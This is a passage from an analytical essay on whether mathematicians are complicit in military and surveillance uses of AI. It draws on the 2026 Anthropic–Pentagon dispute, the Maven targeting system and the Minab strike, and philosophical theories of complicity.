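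A company that agrees to all lawful uses has not ruled out either of the uses that Anthropic prohibited. Warren points out that no US law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. A department directive requires weapon designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite its own directives, and Warren asked whether it planned to. The department also regularly acquires large commercial datasets that contain Americans' personal data.

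The most direct official statement about combat came in an environmental lawsuit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued over gas turbines at an xAI data centre in Mississippi, and the government asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly on national security grounds. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) quotes a declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that the Grok Gov Model, which xAI derived from its commercial products, is "deployed in Maven Smart Systems" for missions "including targeting". The government wanted the data centre to seem indispensable, so its praise for the model deserves some caution, but it had no obvious reason to invent the use in targeting. xAI has adapted a commercial model for war, which is what the Leiden Declaration describes.

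### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In the autumn of 2025, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of its AI platforms. It told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

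Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two bans in emails that the court later examined. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models could remove the reason for the weapons ban but not the reason for the surveillance ban, which would remain until legislators acted.

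Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of possible spying or sabotage. Earlier US measures of this kind had targeted foreign companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky. Hegseth also mentioned the option of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without restrictions.

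Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

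Rival developers accepted the department's standard. xAI had agreed terms for classified use in February, and OpenAI published an account of its own agreement on 28 February, the day after the ban. In July, Warren was still asking what safeguards the eight newer contracts contained and whether OpenAI's wording had changed since February. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that these deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

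Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws. In California it won on most of its claims. On 27 August the district court ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them and had denied it a fair process. The government had first argued that Anthropic might use a back door to access deployed systems, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. The judge added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

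The federal appeals court in Washington considered a broader law, passed in 2018, and upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it stops working for the government. The majority held that motive is irrelevant and that Anthropic could limit what the military can do with later versions of Claude, because it shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly enforces its own terms.

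The exclusion was still in force in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse thought the court would probably agree (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Toh and Mullins wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

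Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes government officials defending the label in May while looking for ways to use Mythos, then Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats. The California court found in August that discussions about adopting Mythos were continuing.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's ban. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven shows satellite images and other intelligence on one screen, and its AI models process the data and help suggest targets. The system combines many programs, and a general-purpose model such as Claude or Grok is only one component.

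*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate was more than one target every 90 seconds. Staff can prepare targets in advance and review several at once, so this rate doesn't show how long they spent on each one. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check whether a target is legitimate.

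One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other counts differ slightly. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This finding, the main official one so far, concerns the strike as a whole and does not establish what AI contributed. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November.

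Accounts of the cause therefore depend on leaks. US officials have told reporters that the strike resulted from outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the unreleased Pentagon review lists similar causes, as well as the military's cuts to staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) identifies the basic fault as a failure to adequately update the military's record of the site after it changed.

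If that account is correct, the error began with people and an old database, and would have been dangerous with any software. AI could still have made it worse. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing procedures.

Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he does not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. This is plausible, since Anthropic cannot directly see how the military uses its model, but it also means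 the company could not have checked whether its customer was keeping to the contract. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a human made the final decision, though this is only his opinion.

The Pentagon's court declaration about Grok doesn't resolve the question either, because it describes what Maven contained in June, nearly four months after the strike. The public record shows that the US military uses general-purpose models in a targeting system and relied on that system during a campaign in which it destroyed a school. The record does not show that such a model picked the school.

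### Surveillance

The contracts contain less information about surveillance. Anthropic banned only the surveillance of Americans, and its policy expressly allowed agencies to analyse foreign intelligence. An agency could perhaps have used Claude to analyse data on a whole foreign population without breaking the terms, but no published document shows that one did. Congress appears to have been told little, since Warren had to ask the Pentagon whether it uses AI to analyse bulk data on Americans, including location data bought from companies, or to select Americans for surveillance.

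One of the better documented cases of mass surveillance using a large AI company's technology comes from Israel. Davies and Abraham (2025), in The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. The agency collected calls from the general population of Gaza and the West Bank. In September 2025 Microsoft said that its review supported parts of the report, including the military's use of its data storage and AI services, and that it had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

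In this case, Microsoft mainly supplied storage. To search recorded calls by topic, an agency also needs speech recognition and perhaps translation, but specialised programs for both existed long before chatbots. So did the tracking software described earlier, which follows people through video. General-purpose models could make surveillance cheaper by reading and summarising what these programs collect, which was one of Anthropic's concerns. But the documented cases support the Leiden Declaration's broad statement that mathematics has applications in mass surveillance more strongly than its narrower claim that companies are selling general-purpose models for it.

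### Bachman's objection

David Bachman, a professor of mathematics and computer science, argued in a June 2026 post in the profbachman newsletter, *The Leiden Declaration*, that the declaration oversimplifies the AI industry. People can use any general-purpose technology in ways that many find unethical, and Bachman found it odd that the declaration mentions AI's dangers to society but not its broader benefits. Bachman cited Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon as evidence that some developers are fighting against "precisely the uses mentioned in the declaration".

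The court records support part of this. Anthropic refused two uses under a direct threat, and in the Washington case it presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as a result. In a second example, Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit, but only after journalists had exposed the surveillance.

Anthropic's objections were narrower than the Declaration's. The Declaration names warfare and mass surveillance without qualification, whereas Anthropic objected to one kind of warfare and to the surveillance of one country's people. It was willing to support offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence work. In his public refusal, Amodei said the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". Michael disputed this, citing an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press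 reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, and Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding. Under the 2025 contracts, all four developers and the military were also expected to share information with each other, and The Intercept reports that the companies were to brief the military on the risks of future models.

Bachman's example also doesn't contradict the Declaration, which says that "some" general-purpose models are being sold for such purposes and so leaves room for a developer that refuses. Even Anthropic's own conduct fits that wording, since the company had been selling Claude to defence agencies for more than a year before the dispute. The objection works better as a criticism of what the Declaration leaves out. A mathematician who follows its advice to consider a tool's developer would want to know that one company set two limits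 and others accepted "lawful operational use", but the Declaration doesn't mention such differences.

### The case for military AI

Governments and their supporters defend these purchases on several grounds, including that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights. Michael made this argument about Anthropic, and Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement by the America First Policy Institute, argues that the military cannot plan around a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Amodei accepts in principle that the Pentagon makes military decisions. The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a weaker reason to ban a company from unrelated business, which the California court found unlawful.

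Commanders also claim that AI improves their decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, said in March 2026 that AI tools helped leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. Feldstein responds that leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. According to unnamed sources, Cooper had told the White House by July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November. Lewis thinks the technology could have a humanitarian use, but says that militaries don't get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

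The remaining argument is about competition. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that Russia and China were moving very fast. He called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", because governments want responsible limits but fear being held back by limits that their adversaries ignore. He argued that this made it urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

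Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed a commitment to 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. The United States and China did not sign, although the United States was among about 60 countries that had endorsed a more modest text at earlier summits. The new principles, like the earlier text, were not legally binding.

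## Whether contributing makes a mathematician complicit

The Leiden Declaration warns that mathematicians risk becoming complicit "by failing to act", but it leaves out most of the reasoning. One way to reconstruct it is:

1. Mathematical work helps companies build certain AI systems.
2. Armies and security agencies use some of those systems to do serious wrong.
3. A person who contributes to a wrong, or fails to act against it, risks sharing responsibility for it.
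4. Therefore, mathematicians who do nothing risk complicity.

The evidence for the first premise is good in general, but it does not show how much mathematics adds to the models that armies buy. The second premise has better support for targeting than for mass surveillance, although no public evidence shows that a general-purpose model selected the target of a wrongful strike.

Even if both premises are true, the models that benefit from mathematics may not be the ones used in wrongful attacks. This objection is fairly weak for general-purpose models and much stronger for specialised theorem provers. The third premise is more doubtful, because it morally equates contributing to a wrong with failing to act against it.

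### What counts as complicity

*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), a summary of the book of the same name, defines complicity as a secondary, at least potentially causal, contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. Robert Goodin is a philosopher, and Chiara Lepora worked for the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières. One of their concerns was humanitarian work, where feeding hungry people can mean supplying a warlord.

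Lepora and Goodin's definition excludes several things that people often call complicity. Suppose an air force deliberately bombs a hospital. The pilots and the commanders who planned the raid are co-principals, each fully responsible for it. A building firm that later wins the contract to rebuild the hospital profits from the bombing but did not contribute to it. A clerk who heard about the plan and kept quiet failed to prevent the bombing. Only someone who helped the air force without being one of the attackers, such as a supplier who knew what the bombs were for, is complicit under their definition.

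*Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) sets out the minimum conditions for complicity in Lepora and Goodin's account. The contribution must be voluntary and not accidental. The contributor must know that they are contributing and that the larger activity is wrong, or be culpably ignorant of these facts, but need not share the wrongdoer's aims.

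A person who meets these conditions is blameworthy *pro tanto*, meaning to some extent and before other considerations are weighed, but may not have acted badly overall. Stanbury and colleagues hold that this creates a duty to respond, and that the response can be modest but must be more than a token gesture. A doctor in a clinic that oversells unproven fertility treatments might challenge the policy, reduce their own part in it, or openly explain why they stay.

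Stanbury and colleagues call it "acquiescence" when someone knows about a problem and lets it continue without contributing to it. They think such a person may also have a duty to act, but they do not call the person complicit. The Declaration's phrase "by failing to act" conflates acquiescence with complicity. A topologist who has never dealt with an AI company and ignores the subject is at most acquiescing.

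Silence can be a contribution. If criminals commit another crime because they know a witness will never report them, the witness has helped. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* proposes a broader account, in which people become complicit through what their silence contributes to deliberation. This could apply to mathematicians who say nothing when a government consults them about an AI company's claims that they know are exaggerated. The account is hard to extend to everyone in the profession. *Complicity at a distance* quotes the philosopher Hannah Arendt's maxim, "Where all are guilty, nobody is". A charge of complicity against all mathematicians would not distinguish a topologist from someone who designs targeting software.

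### Joining in and helping from outside

Modern armies and companies do much of their harm through the combined work of thousands of people, few of whom make any difference alone. In *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) points out that if people are accountable only for their own effects, then nobody is accountable for a harm when no individual made a difference to it, since groups consist of individuals.

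Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a review of his book, reports his figures of about 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 crew members. The same number of people would have died with 999 aircraft, so each aircraft's crew could truthfully say that it had changed nothing.

Kutz replies with what he calls the Complicity Principle, under which people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in the wrong or harm, "independently of the actual difference" they make. A person is connected to the group by a participatory intention, which is an intention to do their part in something the group does together. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, each purchase makes sense only as part of the picnic, and each friend can say "we had a picnic". In the same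 way, each airman can say "we bombed Dresden". The reviewer does not think this makes each airman guilty of homicide, but the airmen do owe things that someone who stayed at home in Iowa does not, such as regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny.

Lepora and Goodin think that Kutz conflates two kinds of involvement. In their 2013 book *On Complicity and Compromise*, they distinguish participating in a project, which people do from the inside, from contributing to it, which they can do from the outside. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Similarly, a country can lend warships to another country at war without entering the war itself. They hold that knowingly contributing from outside is enough for complicity, and that participating is worse.

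They also offer a way to compare degrees of blame. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for complicity. RF is the contributor's responsibility, which depends on how freely they acted and what they knew. BF is how bad the main wrong is. CF is the size of the contribution, including how essential it was and how close it was to the harm. SP is how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

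Nobody can measure these quantities, but invented numbers from 0 to 1 show how the formula works. Someone might act freely and knowingly (RF = 1) and help with a very grave wrong (BF = 0.9) without sharing its purpose (SP = 0). Their blame is 0.45 if their contribution is 0.5, and 0.0000009 if it is one millionth. If someone who contributes one millionth also half shares the purpose (SP = 0.5), their blame rises to just over 0.5. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an RF of 0 and so bears no blame, although the robbers could not have got in without the teller's help.

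Lepora and Goodin agree closely with Kutz on the second half of the formula, since someone who shares the aim can be seriously to blame while making almost no difference. They differ most from him about people who know they are helping but do not share the aim.

### Four mathematicians

The theories agree most about **a staff mathematician on a targeting system**. Suppose she writes the program that assigns aircraft to targets, as part of a team whose joint work gives hers its purpose. Kutz would hold her accountable for any wrong the team does, even if a given strike would have gone ahead without her program. Lepora and Goodin would point to her knowledge, her free choice of job and how close her work is to the harm. They might consider her a co-principal. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* puts consultants in that category if they customise a biometric database so that an oppressive regime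 can track innocent people.

The staff mathematician could object that she only solves optimisation problems. To test such claims, we can ask, as Pauer-Studer does in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, whether people's descriptions of their jobs are coherent given the rules and aims of the organisation that employs them. The mathematician's employer judges her program by how well it helps the air force strike targets, so she cannot describe her success at work without mentioning the strikes.

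If the strikes are justified, none of this makes her complicit, because there is no wrong to be complicit in. A single wrongful strike within a lawful campaign is harder to assess. According to leaked accounts, the Minab school strike resulted from an outdated record of the site. A mathematician who had no reason to suspect the records would not meet Lepora and Goodin's knowledge conditions, but one who had seen warnings about the records and said nothing might meet them. Kutz's principle covers harm as well as wrong, so on his view even the unsuspecting mathematician would probably owe the victims some response.

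**A number theorist whose papers are in a model's training data** is at the other extreme. She shares no project with the developer, which may have taken her papers without asking, so Kutz has little basis for holding her accountable. In *Problematic Accountability*, a later chapter of the same book, he discusses "unstructured" harms such as pollution, which many people cause by acting separately. He concedes that the usual basis for his principle is missing there, because polluters do not intend to pollute together. The number theorist's connection to the harm is weaker than a polluter's, because polluters emit the pollution themselves.

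Lepora and Goodin would reach the same result for a paper from 1995, because its author could not have known that she was contributing to AI. But a mathematician who publishes in December 2026 can easily find out that developers train models on published mathematics and supply some of those models to armies. If she has read the Leiden Declaration, she has been told both things. She may therefore meet the minimum conditions for complicity, if publishing a paper that others then copy counts as a voluntary contribution to their models. Her contribution is so small, however, that her blame is close to zero. It would be odd if reading an appeal against complicity could make a person complicit, which suggests that the minimum conditions are too easy to meet when a contribution is this small.

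A volunteer who writes for an open library of formal proofs works with other contributors to build a reliable, shared body of mathematics. An AI company that trains on the library is an outside user. Kutz uses the term "facilitation" for aiding a wrong without intentionally promoting it, and he treats it separately from joint action. The volunteer belongs in that category, if in any.

On Lepora and Goodin's account, the volunteer is like the person who gives money to the Boy Scout, except that the volunteer gives to everyone. The volunteer also contributes more than the number theorist. Formal proofs are in the form that developers need for automatic marking, and other contributors build on each definition, so one person's work may be part of thousands of later proofs. A volunteer who knows this has something to answer for, though the contribution may be easy to justify, since the same library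 serves students and researchers and helps people find errors in published work. Lepora and Goodin would count those benefits in the volunteer's favour while still acknowledging the other uses.

The disagreement matters most in practice for a mathematician paid to write hard problems for an AI company. Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe they go into land mines as well as consumer goods. The engineer may dislike the mines, but Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company. Kutz also describes Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings in a university laboratory. The US Defense Department funds the laboratory, and its technology will probably go into weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work there can be understood only as part of the larger project.

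The problem-writer resembles the engineer, since both supply a general component and know about one of its uses. But the engineer's company makes the mines, while an AI company sells a model to an army, which decides how to use it. To hold the problem-writer accountable for a wrongful strike, Kutz would have to show that the company takes part in the army's project and that the writer takes part in the company's. The first is plausible if the company adapts its model for targeting, but much less so if it sells the army the same office assistant it sells to everyone else.

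Kutz argues that Miriam cannot sustain her excuse psychologically, but Pauer-Studer objects that some people are good enough at deceiving themselves to do so. Pauer-Studer's own test, applied to the problem-writer, would depend on what the company has set out to do rather than on the writer's state of mind. Someone who writes problems for a company whose declared business includes military contracts can't coherently claim to work only in education.

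Lepora and Goodin would consider what the problem-writer knew, how much the problems improved the model, and how many steps lay between the problems and the harm, without needing to identify a shared project. On this approach the choice of employer matters a great deal, because Anthropic refused two kinds of use while several competitors accepted any lawful use, and a writer can find this out before signing a contract. The fee is evidence that the contribution was voluntary and that the company considered it worth buying, but it does not itself make the writer complicit. A writer with no other income acted less freely than one who wanted a second salary, and is less to blame.

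### The claim that mathematics is neutral

Many mathematicians would reject all of these verdicts because they believe mathematics has no ethical content. *Is there Ethics in Mathematics?* (2025) reviews an article that places this view at level zero of five levels of ethical awareness, along with the view that mathematicians are not responsible for the ethical consequences of mathematics. The article compares people at this level to arms dealers who say that people, not guns, kill people.

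Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, traces his interest in the subject to his undergraduate years, when a lecturer taught him the equation for nuclear diffusion and he used it to calculate the minimum radius of a bomb. Nobody discussed what such knowledge was for. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) recalls lecturing on the theory of computation on the day of a careers fair in October 2015, then spending nine minutes after the lecture asking students to think about who they would let use their skills. The students applauded. He has taught a course on ethics in mathematics since 2016, but it is still optional and has no exam.

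The neutrality claim is partly true, because a theorem is not itself moral or immoral. Kőnig's result about matchings is equally correct whether it is used in a cancer laboratory or a drone. But complicity depends on what people do, and proving, publishing, teaching and selling are all actions. *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) emphasises how much freedom mathematicians have to choose their own definitions and methods, and argues that no human action is ethically neutral. This last claim is too broad to help anyone decide what to do, but it correctly focuses on people's actions rather than on theorems.

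Calling the work "pure" doesn't remove the question either. *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (2021) argues that "pure" and "applied" describe people's purpose in doing mathematics, not its content. An expert may study a topic for its own sake in one decade and apply it in the next. The comparison with guns fits the staff mathematician, who designs a program to direct weapons as a gun-maker designs a product to shoot, but not Kőnig, who designed nothing of the kind.

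In December 2020 Jade Master, a mathematician in Riverside, California, published *The Lie of "It's Just Math"*, an essay against the neutrality defence that asked colleagues to stop letting the military benefit from their work. Master worked in applied category theory, which uses an abstract theory of structures and the relations between them to describe practical systems. Leinster (2020), in a blog post of the same name, lists the essay's four main claims: that the US Department of Defense wants access to mathematicians' community as well as their results, that no mathematics is too abstract to be useful to it, that it wants to make its presence in other communities seem normal, and that it will lie to the people it funds.

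About 60 comments followed in three days, several from people with direct experience. Steve Huntsman, who worked for a defence contractor, called the essay naive and said category theory was still too abstract to be useful. But he also said that while the department funds a field publicly, a parallel effort, often unadvertised, looks for uses. He added that this very rarely produces a capability that someone uses. His account undermines the claim that abstract work is irrelevant, though it also suggests that most of it never reaches a weapon. John Baez quoted a 2017 army funding notice that described homotopy type theory, a foundation for mathematics suited to computer-checked proofs, as "of significant interest in military applications".

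Baez had taken military money himself, through a contractor on a DARPA project. The project was at first about rescuing sailors who fell overboard in a yacht race, but it later changed to "combat search and rescue". The change made him unhappy and was part of why he eventually quit, though the main reason was that the work frustrated him. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, his knowledge changed during the project, so the question of complicity came up again after he had signed. The change also shows that a mathematician may learn little from a project's original description.

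Other commenters did not use the neutrality defence. Steve Awodey led a team with a $7.5 million grant from the US Air Force for homotopy type theory. His position was "it's math!" rather than "it's just math", by which he meant that mathematics is valuable enough to justify taking money from anyone. He was arguing that the value of mathematics outweighs complicity. Lepora and Goodin would allow this argument, but they would still hold against him any contribution he made to a wrong.

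Mike Shulman, who was on the same team, said he was proud of his military funding and called the US military "one of the greatest forces for good in the world today". If he is right, helping the military is usually not complicity, because there is usually no wrong to contribute to. Master and Leinster disagreed with him about the military rather than about what it means to share responsibility. Near the end of the thread, David Corfield made the similar point that people's conclusions followed fairly easily from their view of the political situation, which he thought a blog discussion would hardly change.

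### Hardy and the limits of foresight

Even mathematicians who accept that their work has consequences can say they could not have foreseen them. The best-known example is the British number theorist G. H. Hardy, who wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed very unlikely that anyone would for many years.

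In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the British intelligence agency GCHQ, used number theory to devise a new kind of cipher. The agency kept it secret until 1997. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the same idea independently in 1977, and it became the RSA system. A small example shows how directly it depends on number theory:

- The receiver chooses two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3.
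- To send the number 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64 and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the coded message.
- The receiver raises 31 to a secret power, 7, and divides by 33 again. The remainder is 4, the original number.

This works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. A theorem Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century guarantees that two such powers cancel each other. Since 33 is easy to factor, real keys use primes with hundreds of digits. Armies and spies now depend on ciphers of this kind, and so do banks and hospitals.

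Hardy's forecast held for about three decades, which is arguably "many years". His mistake gave later mathematicians a reason to distrust such forecasts. But it does not make him complicit in anything GCHQ did after he died in 1947, and Euler could not have foreseen any of it.

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a standard that fits both men, under which people are morally responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses of their work, whether or not they intended or foresaw them. Trusilo and Danks imagine a machine that kills a stranger whenever a certain person takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If that person knows nothing about the machine, they are not to blame. But someone who throws a rock at another person's head is still to blame even if they refuse to think about where it will land.

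Trusilo and Danks argue that civilian AI developers bear some responsibility by default for military uses of their work. In one of their examples, the software company Palantir built a battlefield assistant on an open model from EleutherAI, although there is no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for war. They say developers can reduce their responsibility by testing for military capabilities, putting a digital watermark in a model's weights and monitoring how people use the model.

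Their standard would also apply to a hammer-maker, who can foresee that some customer will hit somebody, yet few people would blame the hammer-maker. Trusilo and Danks partly resolve this difficulty by arguing that AI differs from earlier tools because it improves so many other technologies at once. But mathematics has done this for much longer. If a wide range of uses were enough to make someone responsible, mathematicians would be responsible for wars to which they contributed almost nothing. It makes more sense to treat foreseeability as a condition for responsibility, and to let the size and closeness of the contribution determine how much responsibility someone has.

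How well researchers can foresee the uses of their work also depends on their field. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes computer-vision researchers who came across a study linking their field to surveillance and began to notice the cameras on their own campus. They worried that any research to improve AI would require complicity, but more established researchers encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the technology. The worried researchers could foresee the kind of harm their work might do, because recognising people is close to what surveillance software does. A number theorist in 2026 can foresee only that some model may learn a little from a paper and that some army may use the model in some way.

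### One contribution among millions

The number theorist can also argue that her share is too small to matter. Kutz uses the bombing of Dresden to show that this defence fails for people who take part in a joint act. If it excused one airman, it would excuse all 8,000, and nobody would be accountable for burning the city. But his argument depends on the airmen's shared purpose, so it doesn't apply to someone who shares no purpose with the army or with the company that supplies it.

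A different defence is that somebody else would have made the same contribution. *An ethical defense of safer supply* describes an analysis by the philosopher Gregory Mellema, in which people can be complicit by enabling a harm. If Red sells Pat a gun for a murder, Red is complicit even if Pat could have bought one elsewhere. Red's contribution was replaceable but large, since Pat used that gun. A single paper in a training set is both replaceable and tiny, so the example is a stronger objection to a problem-writer who says that others would have taken the job than to the number theorist.

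Developers needed the combined work of generations of mathematicians to train their models on mathematics, but they could have done without almost any single paper. The Declaration's "we" is therefore better read as the profession as a whole, which has societies, journals and publishing agreements and can do things that no member can do alone. Stanbury and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about medicine, where individual doctors often achieve little against commercial pressure and professional bodies may achieve more. On this reading, the number theorist need not worry about serious personal guilt, but she has a reason to support her society if it negotiates over training data.

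### Whether only the users are responsible

An army chooses its own targets, and no mathematician makes it attack a school. This is a good reason to treat the commander as the principal wrongdoer and the mathematician as secondary. But it would excuse the mathematician completely only if responsibility were a fixed amount, so that the more the commander bore, the less was left for anyone else. Lepora and Goodin reject that view even for principals, arguing that each is fully responsible for a joint wrong. If Red sells Pat a gun and Pat commits murder with it, the fact that Red is also to blame doesn't make Pat any less a murderer.

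Putting all the blame on users can also be unfair to them. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility for civilian deaths when soldiers work with AI, warns that operators may become "moral crumple zones", absorbing blame for failures in a system other people designed, much as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers. An officer with a minute to approve a target has to trust the software's identification of it. If the designers knew the software was often wrong and released it anyway, the officer's final decision does not excuse them.

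## How to judge whether work is harmful

The ethics recommendation assumes that mathematicians can tell which work is harmful, since nobody can be complicit in harmless work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* offers no method for this, and its phrase "to the best of your abilities" could mean anything from a moment's thought to months of research before every paper.

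### How much effort to make

Discussing whether mathematicians need a Hippocratic oath, Chiodo explains that doctors can judge harm more easily. A doctor usually has one patient, who has asked for help and can complain if the treatment hurts. A mathematician's work may affect an employer, its customers and people in another country, whose interests often conflict. The mathematician may never meet most of these people or hear how the work affected them.

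It seems reasonable to investigate more carefully when the possible harm is grave and the work is closely connected to it. Some checks take so little time that there is little excuse for skipping them. An applicant to expMath can read DARPA's military justification in the call for proposals, and a job candidate can often find out within an hour whether an AI company has accepted "any lawful use" of its models. A number theorist with no sponsor and no application in mind has little to look up and could stop after a short search.

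Mathematicians can also ask for help. Few of them know how an air force chooses targets or what a court requires before the police can tap a phone, but a former officer or a lawyer could explain these things in an afternoon. Mathematicians can in turn check claims that other people take on trust, such as the error rate a supplier advertises.

### Chiodo and Müller's ten stages

The *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works* (Chiodo and Müller, 2023) offers a more systematic approach. It divides a mathematical project into ten stages, which it calls pillars, and gives questions to answer at each.

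The method follows the steps of a project because a list of good outcomes doesn't tell anyone how to reach them. Chiodo compares such a list to giving a mathematician a differential equation and saying that any function satisfying it will do, which still leaves the mathematician to find the function.

The table gives a shortened version of their main question for each stage. The last column applies each question to an invented project in which a security agency wants software that tracks people in video.

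| Stage | Main question | Applied to the tracking software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deciding whether to begin | Why do this work, and should you do it at all? | Whom does the agency want to follow, and why? |
| 2. Diversity and perspectives | Does the team know enough, and does it understand its own biases? | Has anyone on the team lived under such cameras? |
| 3. Handling data | Did you obtain the data lawfully and morally? | Did the people in the test videos agree to their use? |
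| 4. Manipulating data | Can the team process the data competently and fairly? | Does the software confuse some groups of people more often than others? |
| 5. Turning the problem into mathematics | What are you optimising, and whom does that affect? | Does choosing the least total movement swap two people whose paths cross? |
| 6. Communicating and documenting | Do the people who need your results understand them? | Do operators know how often such swaps happen? |
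| 7. Falsifiability and feedback | Could you detect failure and cope with large-scale effects? | Will people stay away from protests once they know about the cameras? |
| 8. Explainable and safe mathematics | Can you explain the output and monitor the system after release? | Can an inspector find out why the system flagged someone? |
| 9. The politics of the product | What are the wider effects, and whom should you work with? | Could a new government turn the cameras on its opponents? |
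| 10. Emergency response | What will you do, beyond more mathematics, if things go wrong? | Who can switch the system off? |

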